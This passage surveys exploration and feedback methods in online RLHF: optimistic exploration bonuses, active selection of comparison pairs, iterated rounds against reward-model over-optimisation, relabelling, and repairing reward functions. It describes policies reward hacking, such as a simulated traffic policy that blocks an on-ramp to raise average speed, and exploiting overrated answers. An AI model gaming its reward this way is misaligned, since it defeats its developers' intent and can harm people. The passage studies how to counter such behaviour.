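In online preference learning, people or a stronger model compare the current policy's answers after each round of training, and the comparisons are used in the next round. Most systems rely on the policy's randomness to produce varied answers. If the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 100 answers will contain it about 1% of the time.

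The algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) applies the upper-bound idea directly. In each round, it compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The next policy is the best one under these optimistic rewards.

Estimating the uncertainty of every answer is expensive for a large language model, so other methods build optimism into the reward model's training. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine a common formulation, which minimises

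$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \kappa \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons and $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus. The reward model is meant to fit the comparisons but keep its scores high wherever the comparisons leave the reward uncertain.

The formula fails because the maximum in it equals $\beta \ln Z_\beta$, the quantity derived earlier for the ideal policy. Adding a constant to every score raises this maximum without changing the predicted comparisons or the resulting policy, so training can increase the bonus without making the reward model favour unfamiliar answers. Li and colleagues prove that training with this bonus gives the same policies as training without it, so the bonus does not counteract the KL penalty, which favours familiar outputs.

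With some other divergences, the bonus itself pulls the policy back toward the starting policy. Under forward KL, which measures the divergence from the starting policy to the trained one, the bonus is highest when the two policies are identical. Some earlier methods still worked because their implementations used approximations that departed from the formula.

The proposed correction, the General Exploratory Bonus, penalises the policy for putting probability on answers that the starting policy often gives. One version for the usual KL penalty is

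$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This term's downward push is 50 times as strong on an answer that the starting policy gives 50% of the time as on one it gives 1% of the time. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the policy shifts towards rarer answers. In practice, Li and colleagues calculate the bonus only on rejected answers, to avoid making preferred answers less likely. The bonus requires no additional samples.

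The bonus uses rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, but an answer may be rare because it is bad, which a new comparison can reveal.

The experiments trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using comparisons from a reward model. Under the usual KL penalty, ordinary DPO beat the initial Mistral model 78.4% of the time, and three versions of the new bonus beat it 79.7% to 81.0% of the time. For Llama, the win rates were 73.1% for DPO and 74.3% to 75.0% for the new bonus. The uncorrected bonus matched ordinary DPO under KL, as the proof implies. Under another divergence, the Hellinger distance, it lowered the win rate by 1 to 3 points. The best earlier exploration methods came within about a point of the new bonus.

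The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. The share of test problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts averaged 56.9% with DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with the new bonus. Exploration should help most here, because good answers are rare and the check is reliable.

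*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier exploration bonuses for relying on what the current policy tends to produce, even though the reward estimates come mostly from past comparisons. Its bonus is larger for answers whose internal representations are poorly covered by those comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' pessimistic method instead subtracted a similar measure of poor coverage from the estimated reward.

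### Choosing which pairs to label

Exploration bonuses change what a policy generates, but a developer can also generate many answers and use optimism to choose which ones to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) collected one answer to each prompt from each of 30 open-weight models. An ensemble of small scoring networks estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty in that estimate. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a language-model judge decided which was better. The ensemble trained on the new labels before the next batch of prompts.

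They introduced two selection rules, both designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality:

- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the upper bound of one answer to the lower bound of the other.
- **DRTS**, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random set of plausible rewards and takes the highest-scoring answer, then draws another set and takes the lowest-scoring answer.

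For example, suppose the estimates for three answers are 1.0 ± 0.1, 0.8 ± 0.5 and 0.2 ± 0.3. The first and third answers have the largest estimated gap, at 0.8, but DeltaUCB picks the second and third because their gap could be as large as 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the first and third. The judge's label then shows whether the second answer is better than the third. DRTS might choose either pair, depending on the random draws.

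The table shows how much each rule's data improved an 8-billion-parameter model, in percentage points. The policy results are averages over four benchmarks after DPO, and the reward-model results are on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen model's answer over small one's | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
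| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset selected without the active methods. Much of the policy improvement was on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by a language model, but both rules also clearly beat random selection on tests of mathematics and truthfulness.

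Ordinary double Thompson sampling, which looks for two good answers, did worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that it identified good answers, but the pairs differed too little in quality for the policy to learn much from them. Here, an optimistic rule therefore needs to be optimistic about the difference in quality between the two answers. Always preferring the large Qwen model's answer required no labels and gave the best policy under DPO. However, the resulting data trained a poor reward model, and the advantage did not carry over to two other preference-training methods.

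### Repeated rounds of feedback

Collecting comparisons from the latest policy provides labels for responses that the current reward model is likely to have overrated, even without an uncertainty bonus. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds, using AlpacaFarm instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new comparisons per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

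They compared different ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Component | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Use only the latest set, sample from all sets, or combine all sets |
| Reward model | Use only the latest, combine the scores of all models, or average their weights |
| Starting policy | Restart from the base policy, continue from the latest, or start in between |

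Over-optimisation declined over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept positive gold scores at similar distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. However, most methods improved little after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation.

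Combining all the comparisons worked best, partly because the fourth reward model then had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The amount of data can't explain the whole improvement, because reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on a sample of the same size, also prevented the collapse seen in the first round. Comparisons from an optimised policy are evidently more useful for preventing this collapse than the same number from the base policy. Combining several reward models helped little at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million it worked almost as well as combining all the data.

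Restarting from the base policy each time was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the base and later policies gave steady improvement, but some badly over-optimised runs never recovered.

New labels can correct a reward model's errors, but the policy may keep what it already learned from them. Prolonged optimisation also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from. Restarting the policy avoids both problems but also discards useful progress.

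### Relabelling uncertain and influential answers

Policy training produces far more answers than people can judge. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, used an ensemble of reward models to choose a quarter of these answers for relabelling. They kept the half on which the reward models disagreed most and then, from that group, the half whose training gradients had the greatest estimated influence on validation examples. GPT-4 rated the selected answers from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to each reward model's scale, retrained the reward models and then trained the policy further.

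With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the final policy's average gold scores were 0.91 on helpfulness prompts and 0.88 on harmlessness prompts. Retraining on a random quarter of the answers gave scores of 0.79 and 0.71. A policy trained without any relabelling scored 0.64 and 0.74, so random relabelling did not help on harmlessness. Choosing which answers to relabel mattered as much as adding labels. The refined reward models did not improve on reasoning tasks, and Sun and colleagues suggest that too few of the selected answers involved reasoning.

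Selecting for disagreement misses errors that all the reward models share, such as the bad answer that five models overrated in an earlier example. An upper-bound rule would select that answer because its average score was high, and a trustworthy label would then reveal the error.

### Correcting only what the proxy overrates

A new comparison can show that the proxy ranked two trajectories wrongly, but not which score was wrong. Suppose the proxy scores them 8 and 5, and a person prefers the one scored 5. Either raising the 5 to 9 or lowering the 8 to 4 would correct the order. If the proxy's main fault is overrating exploits, lowering the 8 is the better correction.

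*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds this preference into a method called preference-based reward repair (PBRR). PBRR starts from a reward function written by a person and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, people compare trajectories from the policy trained on the corrected reward with trajectories from a reference policy. The training loss encourages three things:

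- The corrected reward should agree with the comparisons.
- The correction should stay close to zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly.
- On misranked pairs, it should stay close to zero on the preferred trajectory, so that most of the change lowers the other one.

The restrictions on the correction weaken over time, because the original reward may also underrate some behaviour.

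The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known reward hacks. In one, a traffic simulation, the original reward was average vehicle speed, and the policy learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that slower cars could not join. A program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. On all four tasks, within the label budget, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. With an ordinary comparison loss, PBRR performed worse and less stably, partly because the corrected reward began to favour poor actions by the reference policy.

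PBRR remained competitive even with a randomly initialised reference policy. Longer training against the repaired reward maintained or improved performance on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually degraded it on an insulin-dosing task.

### When new labels do not make optimism safe

Collecting enough labels to correct the reward model may be too expensive. Halving the confidence radius takes four times as many labels. The bandit guarantee also assumes that the algorithm can try the same option repeatedly, but a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice. A label on one answer therefore helps with other answers only if the reward model generalises well. Generating candidate answers is a further expense. ActiveUltraFeedback, for example, generates 30 for every pair it labels.

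Labelling with a language model is cheaper than using people, and Sun and colleagues found that human ratings matched GPT-4's on 84% to 90% of answers, depending on the score. But agreement doesn't show that either is right. If the labeller shares the reward model's error, new labels reinforce the error. In the two-style example, suppose style B is still worth 0.40 but every new label puts its value at 0.70. The rule would choose B for nearly 100 rounds before trying A again, and its uncertainty about B would shrink around the wrong value.

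The experiments on exploration bonuses and repeated rounds, like other gold-model experiments, do not test this risk. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their method could amplify its judge's biases, and that better reward models may allow stronger over-optimisation.

Exploration can also do harm before the label arrives. Bandit methods were first applied to medical trials, where researchers wanted to learn which treatments worked while giving bad ones to as few patients as possible. A guarantee about the total loss over 1,000 rounds doesn't rule out a patient dying in one of them. PBRR could try an insulin policy that turned out to be dangerous without harming anyone, because the patient was simulated. For a language model, a developer can show exploratory answers to labellers instead of users, and keep those answers out of the training set until the labels come back.
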